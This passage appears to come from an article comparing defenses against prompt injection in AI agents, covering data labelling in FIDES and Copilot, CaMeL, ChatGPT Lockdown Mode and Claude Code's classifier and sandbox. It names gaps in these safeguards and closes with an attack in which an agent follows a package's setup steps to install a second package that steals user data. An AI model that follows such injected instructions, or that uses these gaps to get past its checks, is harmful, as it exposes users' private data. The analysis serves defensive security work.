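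However, Microsoft's documentation calls FIDES experimental and says it works only in Python. Developers also have to label their data. The announcement says FIDES treats a tool's unlabelled output as trusted and public, while the documentation says untrusted and public. The second default is safer against injections, but both could leak private data. For example, FIDES would treat salaries as public if a developer forgot to label a payroll tool.

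GitHub Copilot's command-line agent offers partial isolation through an experimental setting that keeps one label for the whole conversation and checks it before certain GitHub tools run. This is the simple form of label tracking, without Dual LLM's separation. GitHub's MCP server can label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds can't post publicly, since that would complete the lethal trifecta. An agent that has worked only with public or only with private repositories can finish its task without interruption, so the setting is more flexible than removing one of the trifecta's properties in advance. But a bug report from an outsider would wrongly count as trusted if an employee pasted it into a private repository.

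The article's claim is more accurate for CaMeL. Microsoft's releases use FIDES, and Chrome uses only part of CaMeL's idea, so neither runs a CaMeL-style interpreter that tags every value.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outside communication by limiting the network requests that could carry stolen data. OpenAI says injections can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and the accuracy of its answers. The mode is optional and intended for people at higher risk. Willison likes the design but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

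Anthropic relies more on its models and a classifier. Claude Code includes a sandbox enforced by the operating system, but McKerchar notes that users have to turn it on. Auto mode, which uses the classifier, became the default on most plans in August 2026. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

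That result weakens the case for accepting isolation's drawbacks in everyday coding, though Willison wants more independent confirmation. He also describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The agent follows a software package's instructions to download model files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package steals the user's data. The command looks like routine setup, so a classifier may well approve it. A sandbox without private files or open network access would limit the theft even if the classifier approved the command.
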